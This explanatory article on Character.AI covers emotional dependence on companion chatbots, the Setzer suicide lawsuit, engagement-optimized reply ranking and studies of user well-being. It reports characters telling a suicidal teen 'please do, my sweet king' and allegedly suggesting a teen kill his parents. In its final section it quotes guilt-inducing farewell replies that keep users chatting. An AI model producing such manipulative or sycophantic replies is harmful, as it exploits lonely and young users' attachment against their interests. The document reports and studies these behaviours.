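# Character.AI and the debate over emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots

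## What Character.AI offered and the first warnings, 2021 to early 2024

Character.AI is a website and app where people talk with chatbot characters, most of them made by other users. A character can be a video game hero, a dead physicist, a therapist or a boyfriend. A language model, a program that predicts the next words of a text, generates their replies. By October 2024 the site had more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them 24 or younger, according to figures collected in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026). After Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user, died by suicide in 2024, the company became the usual example in arguments about whether people can become emotionally dependent on chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

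The argument is older than the lawsuits. The founders had co-signed one of the main warnings before they opened the site to the public.

### What the founders said it was for

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model it was keeping in-house. De Freitas had started that project, and Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

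Character.AI opened a test version in September 2022, and within weeks loneliness was part of Shazeer's pitch. In The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, he said he wanted a product for "millions and billions of people" and mentioned the millions who felt isolated or needed someone to talk to. In April 2023 he said on the technology podcast No Priors, in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer* (2023), that many users were "lonely or troubled" and that it was "just terrific" that people used the characters for emotional support. That July he told Fortune (2023) that he liked to joke, "we're not going to replace Google. We're going to replace your mom."

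Character.AI offered more than companionship. The company's own list of suggested uses included entertainment and education, and role-playing games were popular from the start. Shazeer also had a motive that had little to do with loneliness. He wanted much larger models, and somebody would only pay for them if he could show a hugely valuable application. Dialogue looked like a good candidate because it was "the world's number one pastime", he told the venture capital firm a16z in an interview. He said on No Priors that the company would let users decide whom the product was for.

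### How a conversation works

A user starts by picking a character or writing one. Writing one can take less than a minute. The creator supplies a name and a greeting, the character's opening message, which sets the scene for the user and gives the model its first lines to continue from. The creator can also add a short description, a longer one of up to 500 characters, and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters for backstory. Of the characters Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33% had a long description and 4% a definition, so the model usually improvises from a name and about a paragraph of text.

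Suppose the greeting puts the user in a detective's office at midnight, and she types that her brother is missing. The software sends the model the character's text and the recent conversation, and the model writes what such a detective would plausibly say next. If she dislikes the reply, she can ask for others and keep the one she prefers. She can also give replies a star rating. The reply she keeps becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so her choices gradually move the story toward her taste.

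The model could process only a limited amount of text at once, so it lost the early parts of long conversations. Shazeer said on the No Priors podcast that memory was a priority because users wanted their "virtual friends" to remember them.

A line at the top of every chat reminded users that everything characters said was made up. De Freitas compared it to the disclaimer on a film that takes liberties with real events. Shazeer thought presenting the chatbots as characters protected users from some of the risks.

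### The terms of the argument, and some early warnings

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker markets it for that purpose.

Anthropomorphism means treating a machine as if it had human thoughts or feelings, which people can do even when they know it is a machine. Parasocial attachment is a bond with a figure who cannot return it, such as a singer or a character in a novel. Attachment to a Character.AI character is an unusual case because the character replies.

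Users are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or company, they find it hard to cut back, and other parts of their lives suffer. Fondness or heavy use alone is not enough, so someone who chats for two hours every evening but still sleeps, works and sees friends is not dependent in this sense.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. Manipulation is influence that works through guilt, fear or pressure and bypasses the person's own judgement. Software can produce either without intending anything. If a user writes that he might skip his sister's birthday to stay in and chat, the reply "Good for you, she never appreciated you anyway" is sycophantic because it goes along with what he was already inclined to do. The reply "So you'd leave me here alone? I thought you cared" is manipulative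 because the pressure comes from the chatbot.

The oldest precedent is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. It used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

Google's 2022 paper on its language model LaMDA, with Shazeer and De Freitas among its authors, similarly warned that people tend to "anthropomorphize and extend social expectations to nonhuman agents", even when they know they are talking to an AI. If that is right, the line at the top of the chat is a weak safeguard, because it tells users something they already know. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, researchers behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot popular in China, warned more specifically that users "might become addicted" after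 chatting for a very long time. As one safeguard, they had the bot suggest going to bed if somebody started a conversation at 2 a.m.

Some evidence also came from users, mostly of Replika, an app that sells a single customizable companion. Lee and Joseph summarize 2023 studies in which users who saw their Replika as more humanlike tended to be more attached to it, in some cases to the point of dependence. It isn't clear which caused which, since attachment could also make the chatbot seem more human. Other studies they cite found that some users felt burdened when their Replika talked about its own worries, and that some users said Replika had improved their well-being and their relationships with people.

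### How engagement optimization works

Engagement optimization means training or designing a product to increase how long and how often people use it. A chatbot company first collects signals that a user liked a reply, such as a rating or continued chatting. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those signals, and favors the replies that the reward model scores highly.

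The clearest early account comes from Chai, another app where people chat with invented friends and characters. The company published its method in March 2023, in a paper by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They had 50 million snippets of conversation, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a record of what the user did next. In the simplest version a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message. In other versions it counted if the user didn't ask for a replacement, or gave it enough stars. The reward model learned to estimate

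$$R(r) = P(\text{engaging} \mid \text{reply } r, \text{ conversation so far}).$$

The chat model then wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. The system steered replies only through this selection and never changed the chat model itself.

To test this, Irvine and colleagues randomly gave some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. Short trials compared the average number of messages a user sent per session. A longer trial followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and counted how many were still coming back. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

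| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. They are also relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 new users would have stayed anyway, a 30% gain means 130 stay.

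The replies that did most to keep people typing were not the ones that did most to bring them back a month later. "Engagement" can therefore mean several targets, and a company has to choose which to pursue.

This is good evidence that the technique increases retention, since the tests randomly assigned large groups of users. The paper is rough, with a few results still marked "X", and most of its authors worked for the company whose product they were testing. A bigger limitation is that they didn't measure how users were doing. People may come back because the writing is better or because they find it hard to stay away, and retention figures can't distinguish between the two. Even response speed affected engagement, as an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

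### What is known about Character.AI's own training

Character.AI has published nothing comparable. What it has disclosed is fairly general:

- In December 2022 it said that it had trained and aligned its models from scratch. It also told creators that star ratings would slowly influence how a character responded.
- It bought human-made training data as well. In a vendor's announcement, *Character.AI Joins Forces with Pareto.AI to Improve Conversational AI Models*, the founding researcher Romal Thoppilan praised the vendor's on-demand experts.
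- In an August 2024 statement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, the company said it would use more outside models and put more resources into post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves.
- By November 2025 it was describing fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on user feedback, according to a summary of its engineering blog by Ellis (2025), in *Character.AI’s Kaiju*.
- Its privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats as of July 2026, by the automated reading of Terms.Law (2026).

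In *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, an explainer for the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, Carlton writes that the platform is "deliberately designed to maximize user engagement". Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, judged that the companions "are designed to create emotional bonds". Both critics base their judgements on how the product behaves and what the company stood to gain, and neither cites a training document.

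No public document has surfaced that shows Character.AI training its models on time spent, though there is some basis for inferring that it did. The investor a16z praised a model that "captures and holds the consumer's attention", and wrote that companies able to feed user engagement back into their models would be among the big winners. Shazeer said on the No Priors podcast that people who sent a message on a given day were active for about two hours, and called this "a great metric". Neither statement describes how the company trained its models.

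Chai also tried a reward model that learned only from star ratings, and the best version still lengthened conversations by about 10%. A company can therefore make conversations longer by training on what users say they like, even without training on conversation length. It is unknown whether this happened at Character.AI.

### Charlotte

In January 2023 a software engineer using the name "blaked" described falling in love with a Character.AI character in a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about the dangers of advanced AI. He shared that worry, knew how language models worked, and had thought of them as "stupid autocompletes". He had also just come out of a relationship after a bad year, though he warned readers not to explain the story away by this.

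He created a character called Charlotte with a one-line prompt promising the ultimate "GFE", or girlfriend experience. He expected something crude that would soon bore him, but got philosophy and sarcasm. By his account, he grew attached in ordinary steps. An unexpectedly good answer made him laugh, and he relaxed and talked for longer. The character never got tired, had to leave or judged him for coming back, and he missed it when he stopped. Before long, he enjoyed its company more than that of 99% of people.

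He understood the technology, but he reasoned that Charlotte was a character running on a computer, much as his own personality was a character running on a brain. When Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt guilty. He began planning a system that would give it a better memory. He stopped feeling this way only when he restarted the chat with the same prompt and the character cheerfully described manipulating people's minds for a living.

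One commenter objected that blaked had himself done much to make the conversation convincing, by talking to Charlotte as if courting it and changing the subject whenever a reply stopped making sense. The commenter tested the character more bluntly by asking how to bring a dead cow back to life, and Charlotte recommended a local necromancer.

Another commenter replied that this missed the point, because Blaked already knew he was talking to a machine and was willingly deceiving himself to have a certain kind of experience. Blaked said this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words. He admitted that when a reply made no sense, he scrolled through alternatives and kept the best one, so the site's regenerate button effectively let him avoid contradictions.

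Blaked posted a later transcript and another forum member vouched for him, but one man's story can't show how common such attachments are. A skeptic in the comments thought only emotionally immature or ungrounded people were at risk. Blaked answered that he would have said the same a few weeks earlier. Another commenter had found the post after developing romantic feelings for several Character.AI bots and was trying to quit cold turkey.

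For many readers, though, the lesson was about AI in general. The forum's standard fear was of a system that pursues a goal and manipulates people to reach it. Charlotte suggested a less dramatic danger, that AI could drive people crazy just by "flailing around in ways that humans find highly appealing". One commenter wrote that it would be enough to generate text that maximized some metric and then spread it. Another thought that YouTube's recommendations already worked this way on a much larger scale. Chai's reward model, which its makers described two months later, is a small and mild example. It had no goal concerning anyone's feelings, and in its simplest form it predicted only whether the user would send another message.

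## Sewell Setzer's death and the dispute over the chatbot's role, 2024 to January 2026

Sewell Setzer III was the 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, whose death made Character.AI notorious. Unlike Blaked, he left no explanation of what had drawn him in. Most of what is known about his use of the app comes from his chat logs, his journal and his family, and people have interpreted that record in very different ways.

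### Ten months on the app

Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after his 14th birthday. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), a magazine article, gives the fullest account, drawing on chats that his mother, Megan Garcia, recovered after his death. He tried several characters, including a teacher and a therapist. By the summer he was talking almost daily to one that another user had modeled on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in *Game of Thrones*. He called it Dany. Some of the role-play was romantic or sexual, and at other times he told it about his day.

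His family saw him change but didn't know about the app. He quit basketball that summer. At the end of August he got his first demerit at school, for falling asleep in class after a marathon session the day before, and in October he got seven. His parents looked through his social media and found nothing alarming. They sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and advised less time on social media. The lawsuit says the therapist hadn't heard about Character.AI either. Setzer had a childhood diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome, but his mother said he had never had serious mental health problems before.

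In February 2024, after Setzer had more trouble at school, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't stop thinking about Dany. On February 28 he found the phone and told the character that he loved it and would come home to it. It asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what it would think if he came right now, it replied, "please do, my sweet king." He died that evening.

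He had talked to the character about suicide before. Barron found that its replies discouraged him when he mentioned suicide explicitly but encouraged him when he wrote about "coming home". A program that continues a story would be expected to respond in roughly this way, because in a fantasy romance "coming home" usually means a literal return. A person who remembered the earlier conversations might have understood the phrase as a reference to suicide.

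The people who built the app already knew about the problem. Former Google employees told Barron that the team Shazeer and De Freitas led on an earlier chatbot had discussed suicide at length. It was easy to get the bot to respond well to an explicit statement, but people in crisis often speak in hints. The team's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such situations, and later left with the founders for Character.AI.

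Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for defective goods.

### He reportedly knew that Dany was not a person

Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who broke the story, wrote that Setzer knew there was no human on the other side of the screen. But the lawsuit filed by Setzer's mother, *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), alleges that he, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the character wasn't real.

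Setzer wrote in his journal that Dany loved only him and was waiting for him, and that he would "shift" to its world. It is unclear from the journal whether he believed this literally, was deep in a story he had helped to make up, or moved between the two.

The question matters because the usual remedy is a disclaimer. As Google's LaMDA paper implied, that does little for someone who already knows the chatbot isn't a person and is attached anyway.

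Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) explain how that is possible by treating chatbots as fiction. They start from the philosopher Kendall Walton's idea that people engage with stories as children play make-believe. A viewer can be frightened by the snakes in a horror film without believing that any are in the room, and telling her they are fake won't calm her much. A chatbot user is in a similar position, except that the chatbot replies to him, refers to his life, and appears in a window like the one he uses to text his friends. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction.

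The disclaimer that everything characters say is made up did little for Setzer on either account. He already knew this if Roose is right, and if the complaint is right, the disclaimer was on his screen for ten months without convincing him. A blunter disclaimer might still help a user who really is confused.

### The argument from harmful design

Critics of the company made an argument that runs roughly like this:

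1. Humanlike design makes users attached to a chatbot.
2. Character.AI gained from that attachment.
3. Minors could not be expected to protect themselves from it.
4. The harm therefore came from the company's design choices, and the company is responsible for it.

To support the first premise, the complaint points to small features, such as the three dots that appeared while the software prepared a reply, as if somebody were typing, and characters that stuttered and wrote "uhm". Garcia's lawyers argue that these features were unnecessary and that the company chose them because they kept people on the app. In *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode about the case, the group's policy director Camille Carlton described characters that apologized for replying slowly and said they had been having dinner. She was struck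 most by remarks such as "please don't ever leave me", which build attachment gradually over months. In *Move fast and break people?*, an ethics paper on the company, Bakir and McStay (2025) call two of the mechanisms "dishonest anthropomorphism" and "emulated empathy". They also worry about users who have trouble separating role-play from real life. They accept that companions may have benefits, and ask for rules that weigh those against safety.

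On the second premise, Megan Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that for these companies "children's emotional dependence means market dominance". The figures in her own lawsuit complicate that motive. Her lawyers estimate that Character.AI had about 139,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, which brought in about $1.4 million, far less than its running costs of $30 million. They argue that the real gain was the data, because young users' private conversations are hard to get and could train better models. They say Google's $2.7 billion payment in August 2024 to license the technology and rehire the founders reflected that value. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that anybody trained the characters to create dependence.

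The third premise has the most support. The complaint cites research showing that the parts of the brain that control impulses and weigh risk mature late. It also alleges that the app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until about July 2024. Roose found that in October 2024 the company still had no parental controls and no safety features specifically for minors.

Common Sense Media tested the product for its April 2025 risk assessment, with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford. Its testers opened accounts modeled on teenagers and adults, then tried to draw out harmful behavior, including sexual misconduct, manipulation, verbal abuse and encouragement of self-harm. Every test account met characters that claimed to be real or to have feelings, although the same characters often said they weren't human. Obvious statements about self-harm usually led to a hotline number or another suitable reply,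 but subtler ones often did not. When a tester showed signs of mania, such as not eating and hearing voices, a character that had earlier expressed concern became enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. Some testers found that voice mode removed almost all the restrictions on teen accounts, and they also stopped noticing the disclaimer.

The organization concluded that nobody under 18 should use the app, though it granted that characters could encourage creativity and let teenagers raise things they couldn't discuss elsewhere. Its tests took place more than a year after Setzer's death, after the company had added safeguards. They show what the app could do when people tested its limits, but they didn't measure how often ordinary teenagers got such replies or what happened to them afterwards. In its assessment, the organization also listed Setzer's death as evidence and stated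 as fact that a character encouraged him to take his life, which was the point in dispute.

The critics' second main example was "J.F.", a 17-year-old in Texas. The two groups representing Garcia filed a suit over him and another minor in December 2024, the think tank AEI reported. J.F. had started using the app at 15. According to Common Sense Media's summary, he isolated himself, lost weight and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. When his parents limited his screen time, a character allegedly suggested killing them for it, and he became violent toward them. If the allegation is accurate, the character made a teenager's ordinary grievance much worse, an extreme form of sycophancy. The company responded that it now had a separate model for teenagers that made sensitive content less likely, according to Michigan Public (2024).

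J.F.'s case made it harder to treat Setzer's as an isolated one. But both accounts came from lawsuits by the same lawyers, who were looking for such cases. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, said on the podcast that her group had been waiting for a concrete case of AI harming a child.

### The reply: many causes, and an old kind of panic

Four law professors set out the opposing view in *Human Problems*, an essay on the technology policy blog Techdirt. They argue that suicide has no single cause. Researchers find that risk builds up from personal, family and social conditions, and redesigning an app would not fix many of these, such as scarce mental health care and underfunded school counseling. The professors point out that Setzer had other recognized risk factors, including anxiety, depression, withdrawal from teachers and classmates, and severe lack of sleep. He had also told characters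 that he was lonely. They argue that he may have gone to the app because he was already in distress, and that blaming it makes another death more likely by drawing attention away from the conditions that caused the distress.

They also think people have made this mistake many times before. People blamed comic books and rock music for delinquency, and video games for violence. Barron recounts that grieving parents also sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne, the maker of *Dungeons & Dragons* and the maker of the video game *Mortal Kombat*, and lost all of the suits.

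The history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the works were harmless. Courts often rejected such suits because the law protects expression or because the parents couldn't prove a causal link. Chatbot companies also have more control over their products than the makers of older media. A novelist can't see how a particular reader is taking the book, or change it once it is sold. Voinea and colleagues note that a chatbot company can monitor conversations for dangerous patterns and update the model at any time. They conclude that the company is morally responsible for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, even though it can't control every reply. By that standard, the discussions at Google count against the founders.

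Character.AI expressed sympathy for the family and said that its rules prohibited the promotion of suicide. After the lawsuit, it described clearer disclaimers, a notification after an hour of use and a narrower set of characters for minors. It had also recently begun showing some users a pop-up with a suicide prevention hotline, but Roose reported that the pop-up wasn't active when Setzer died.

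The company defended itself in court on free speech grounds. In its January 2025 motion to dismiss, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, it argued that the suit "would impose liability for expressive content" and violate the rights of millions of users. In a later brief, it added that the US Constitution's First Amendment protects listeners whatever the source of the speech, according to the National Constitution Center. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh agreed with the company, telling Barron that the government could otherwise forbid AI models to criticize it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who studies AI, called the company's position "absurd" because no one is expressing anything through a character. Under this defense, the company could win even if the chatbot's words contributed to a death.

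### What the logs can and cannot show

The two sides disagree more about blame than about the facts. Jain said that other factors may have been at play in Setzer's life and that nobody on her side disputed this. The law professors accept that a chatbot might sometimes be a "but-for" cause of a death, meaning that the death would not have happened without it. But they doubt that the link is usually direct enough to count as "proximate" cause, which the law also requires.

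Chat logs are good evidence of what the software produced. They show that the character encouraged Setzer to "come home" and expressed love and jealousy. They also contradict the professors' claim in the Techdirt essay that, according to the complaint, the system promptly halted his earlier conversations about suicide. The original complaint alleges that the character kept returning to the subject after he raised it.

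Garcia could recover only some of the conversations, however. Users can rewrite a character's replies, and the company told Roose that some of the more explicit replies had been edited, presumably by Setzer. Most had not, and Roose had similar conversations about depression and self-harm on his own account. But in September 2023, a character built for emotional support urged Setzer to talk to his family or friends or call a hotline, and he told it that it didn't understand.

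Critics rely on the timing, since Setzer had seemed well before he downloaded the app and his troubles began afterward. But such troubles often begin in early adolescence, and a boy who is becoming depressed may look for undemanding company. Setzer's use of the app could have caused his withdrawal or resulted from it, and each could have made the other worse. Chat logs cannot show how he would have fared without the app.

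Some of the other risk factors the professors list may themselves be effects of the app. Garcia alleges that it caused Setzer's lack of sleep, his lateness and much of his depression. If late-night chats kept him awake and exhaustion deepened his depression, the exhaustion was part of the app's effect and not a rival explanation. His poor sleep therefore supports neither side until its cause is known.

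Assessing the chatbot's role also requires separating three possible effects. Months of use might have damaged Setzer's health, losing access to the character might have hurt him, or the last reply might have influenced what he did that evening. Garcia came to think the loss of access was central. She told Barron that she had first seen an addiction, and later understood that her son had been grieving for someone in his mind. The logs are most directly relevant to the last reply, but although they record what he read, his reasons still have to be inferred.

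More cases alone would not show how Character.AI affects suicide risk. Jain estimated in July 2026 that about 250 people had contacted her organization about harms they attributed to chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). That is enough to justify an investigation, but Character.AI alone had millions of young users. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide even if the app has no effect, and others might be alive because of it. Estimating the effect requires comparing users with similar people who don't use the app.

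### The ruling and the settlement

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the lawsuit go ahead. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died.

Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to the reply that urged Setzer to come home, because that reply was both an output of the design and a line in a story.

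The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, though some coverage treated it as a ruling that AI output isn't protected. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the output, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism, and allowed the product liability claims against the company, its founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called her First Amendment analysis "cursory".

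The trial was set for November 2026. Jurors could have examined the full chat records and the company's internal documents, and heard experts on both sides testify about how the app had affected Setzer. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app had contributed to his death.

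## Studies of dependence and manipulation, 2025 to September 2026

The settlement left the claims about Setzer's death untested, but by then researchers had begun studying Character.AI's users more broadly. They mostly compared users with one another, so their results show more clearly which users are struggling than why.

### How many people use it for companionship

The share of Character.AI users who appear to use it for companionship depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters. When asked to choose one main purpose from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity, 11.8% chose companionship. When asked to describe their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their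 own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 who donated chat logs, which contained about 465,000 messages, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

Someone who mostly plays out adventure stories might call his favorite character a friend, and might once have asked it for advice about a breakup. He would count toward the two higher figures but not the lowest. The 92.9% doesn't mean that nearly everyone has an AI companion, because a single conversation was enough to count, the classifier included some romantic role-play that may have been fiction, and donors chose which chats to share. It does suggest that a company that asked users only for their main purpose would badly underestimate how often they turn to characters for support.

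Of the conversations in which donors revealed the most about themselves, 18% involved suicidal thoughts, so Setzer's use of a character to talk about suicide was evidently not an isolated case.

### Heavy users and companionship users

To measure well-being, Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with six statements, on topics such as loneliness and life satisfaction, on a seven-point scale and averaged the ratings. They measured intensity of use by asking about the time people spent with chatbots, the number they confided in, and attitudes such as pride in using them.

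More intense users reported higher well-being, while people who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being. These findings are compatible because each comparison holds the other factor constant. Among users with the same main purpose, those one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) higher on intensity had well-being 0.27 higher. Among equally intense users, those who came mainly for companionship had well-being 0.48 lower. The figures are labeled standardized, but the paper's other numbers make sense only if well-being is still on the seven-point scale. The companionship gap is therefore about half a point, almost the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships.

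It isn't clear why intense use was associated with feeling better. The scale may partly explain the link, because someone who proudly tells people about a hobby is probably fairly happy. The link also disappeared in the analysis of donated chats. The companionship link is more robust, as it appeared with all three measures of companionship.

The researchers also report that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among intense users. For other users, each extra standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 more well-being. For companionship users, that association was 0.31 lower, or almost exactly zero. Heavy companionship users were no unhappier than light ones, but they lacked the advantage that other heavy users had. By contrast, companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots did report lower well-being, by about 0.30 per standard deviation.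 Both patterns appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, which put only about 130 people in the companionship group.

Participants answered the survey only once, so their unhappiness may have come before their use of the app for companionship. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, and those with few people to confide in had much lower well-being whatever they used the app for. The researchers tested whether companionship use made up for having a small circle of friends and found no sign that it did.

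### The same users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. By then, 108 had quit using chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number describing them in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. Heavier users were less likely to quit, but people who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to quit as anyone else. This is weak evidence against the idea that companionship is especially hard to give up, though the researchers didn't report whether those who stayed had tried to leave.

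The paper's main claim is that sustained use goes with lower well-being because it goes with less time among people. In the model for intensity of use, one standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 of a standard deviation less in-person contact. One standard deviation more contact went with about 0.14 more well-being. To get the size of the whole path, multiply the two:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

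If well-being scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. This average difference is very small, but a few people could still be doing much worse.

The estimates don't really support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being. After the researchers accounted for contact, intensity of use still had a coefficient of −0.06, more than twice the size of the path through contact. This coefficient was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. Among people still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and statistically significant.

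More important for the argument about harm, chatbot use at the start of the study had no clear direct link to well-being a year later. Among people with equal well-being at the start and equal use a year later, those who had used chatbots more at the start were not detectably worse off. Chatbot use may affect people only while it lasts, or people may use chatbots more when they already feel low.

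The study can't establish whether chatbot use reduced people's in-person contact and well-being or whether people used chatbots more after losing contact with others. The figures for current chatbot use, in-person contact and later well-being all come from the second survey, and the first survey didn't ask about in-person contact. Suppose a woman moves to a new city in the tenth month after the first survey. She sees fewer people, feels worse, and spends her evenings chatting with a character. Her answers would look the same as those of someone whom a chatbot had drawn away from her friends. Adjusting for how she felt in the first survey wouldn't account for the move, which came later. In one check, the researchers replaced current chatbot use with combinations of earlier and current use that gave more weight to use at the first survey. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened.

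The other problem is that 62.9% of the original participants dropped out. Most had stopped using the recruitment website, but heavier chatbot users and happier people were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but this would not remove the bias if the people who lost control of their chatbot use were also the ones who stopped answering surveys.

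### Teenagers who wanted to stop

Both surveys covered only adults, and neither measured emotional dependence as such. The most detailed evidence on teenagers comes from a Drexel University study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). It analyzed 318 posts from January 2023 to April 2025 on Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who described themselves as 13 to 17.

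In most posts, the writer didn't say why they had started using the app. Emotional reasons were the most common in the rest. In 39 posts the writer described the app as a way to cope with stress or escape from problems, in 24 they mentioned loneliness, and in 13 they wanted help with their mental health. Ten posts were by people who had come to write stories, and eight were by people who had been bored. Some teenagers had made characters to stand in for a missing or unkind parent.

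The researchers then looked for six signs of behavioral addiction that others have used to study gaming and social media. The table shows the kind of post they found most often for each sign.

| Sign | Most common form | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with oneself or other parts of life | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 |
| Salience, or dominating a person's thoughts | Strong attachment to characters | 43 |
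| Withdrawal | Distress or anger at changes to the site | 22 |
| Relapse | Returning after quitting | 15 |
| Tolerance, or needing more over time | Casual use that became serious | 13 |
| Mood modification | Chatting in order to feel better | 13 |

Complaints about site updates are weak evidence of dependence because any annoyed customer might make them, and only five posts described thinking about the characters after quitting. The conflict posts are stronger evidence. In 40 of them, teenagers wrote that they put the app ahead of everything else, and one had skipped classes to use it.

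In 40 posts, teenagers described gradually realizing that the app was doing harm, and in 36 they asked how to quit. Eighteen teenagers used it less once they had new friends, a partner or something else to do. Another 17 left because stricter filters had made the characters boring. One teenager grieved when favorite characters disappeared, although the teenager called the dependence very unhealthy. Garcia came to believe that her son had grieved in a similar way.

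Another user felt anxious when away from a character, and felt bad when chatting with it because it was fake. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot.

None of this shows how common dependence is. Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for terms such as "addict", "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit", so the 60 frustrated posts are 19% of the search results and don't measure the share of teenage users who feel that way. The forum has over 2.5 million members, so the search could have found 318 such posts whether dependence was common or very rare. It also missed anyone who was struggling and didn't post about it.

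### What characters write when users say goodbye

Camille Carlton had been struck by characters that begged users not to leave, but her examples couldn't show how often this happened. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured this on six apps, with 200 goodbyes on each. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but a language model played the user, exchanging four messages with a chatbot before sending a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now." On Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative and almost always agreed.

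On Character.AI, 53 of the 200 replies (26.5%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, had no manipulative replies.

The researchers defined manipulation broadly enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. They also didn't separate out cases where a chatbot may have been playing its role, such as a jealous vampire on Character.AI who blocks the door.

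To test whether these replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the team had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
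|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm\*" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye altogether, was rare in the apps, and the experiment left it out.

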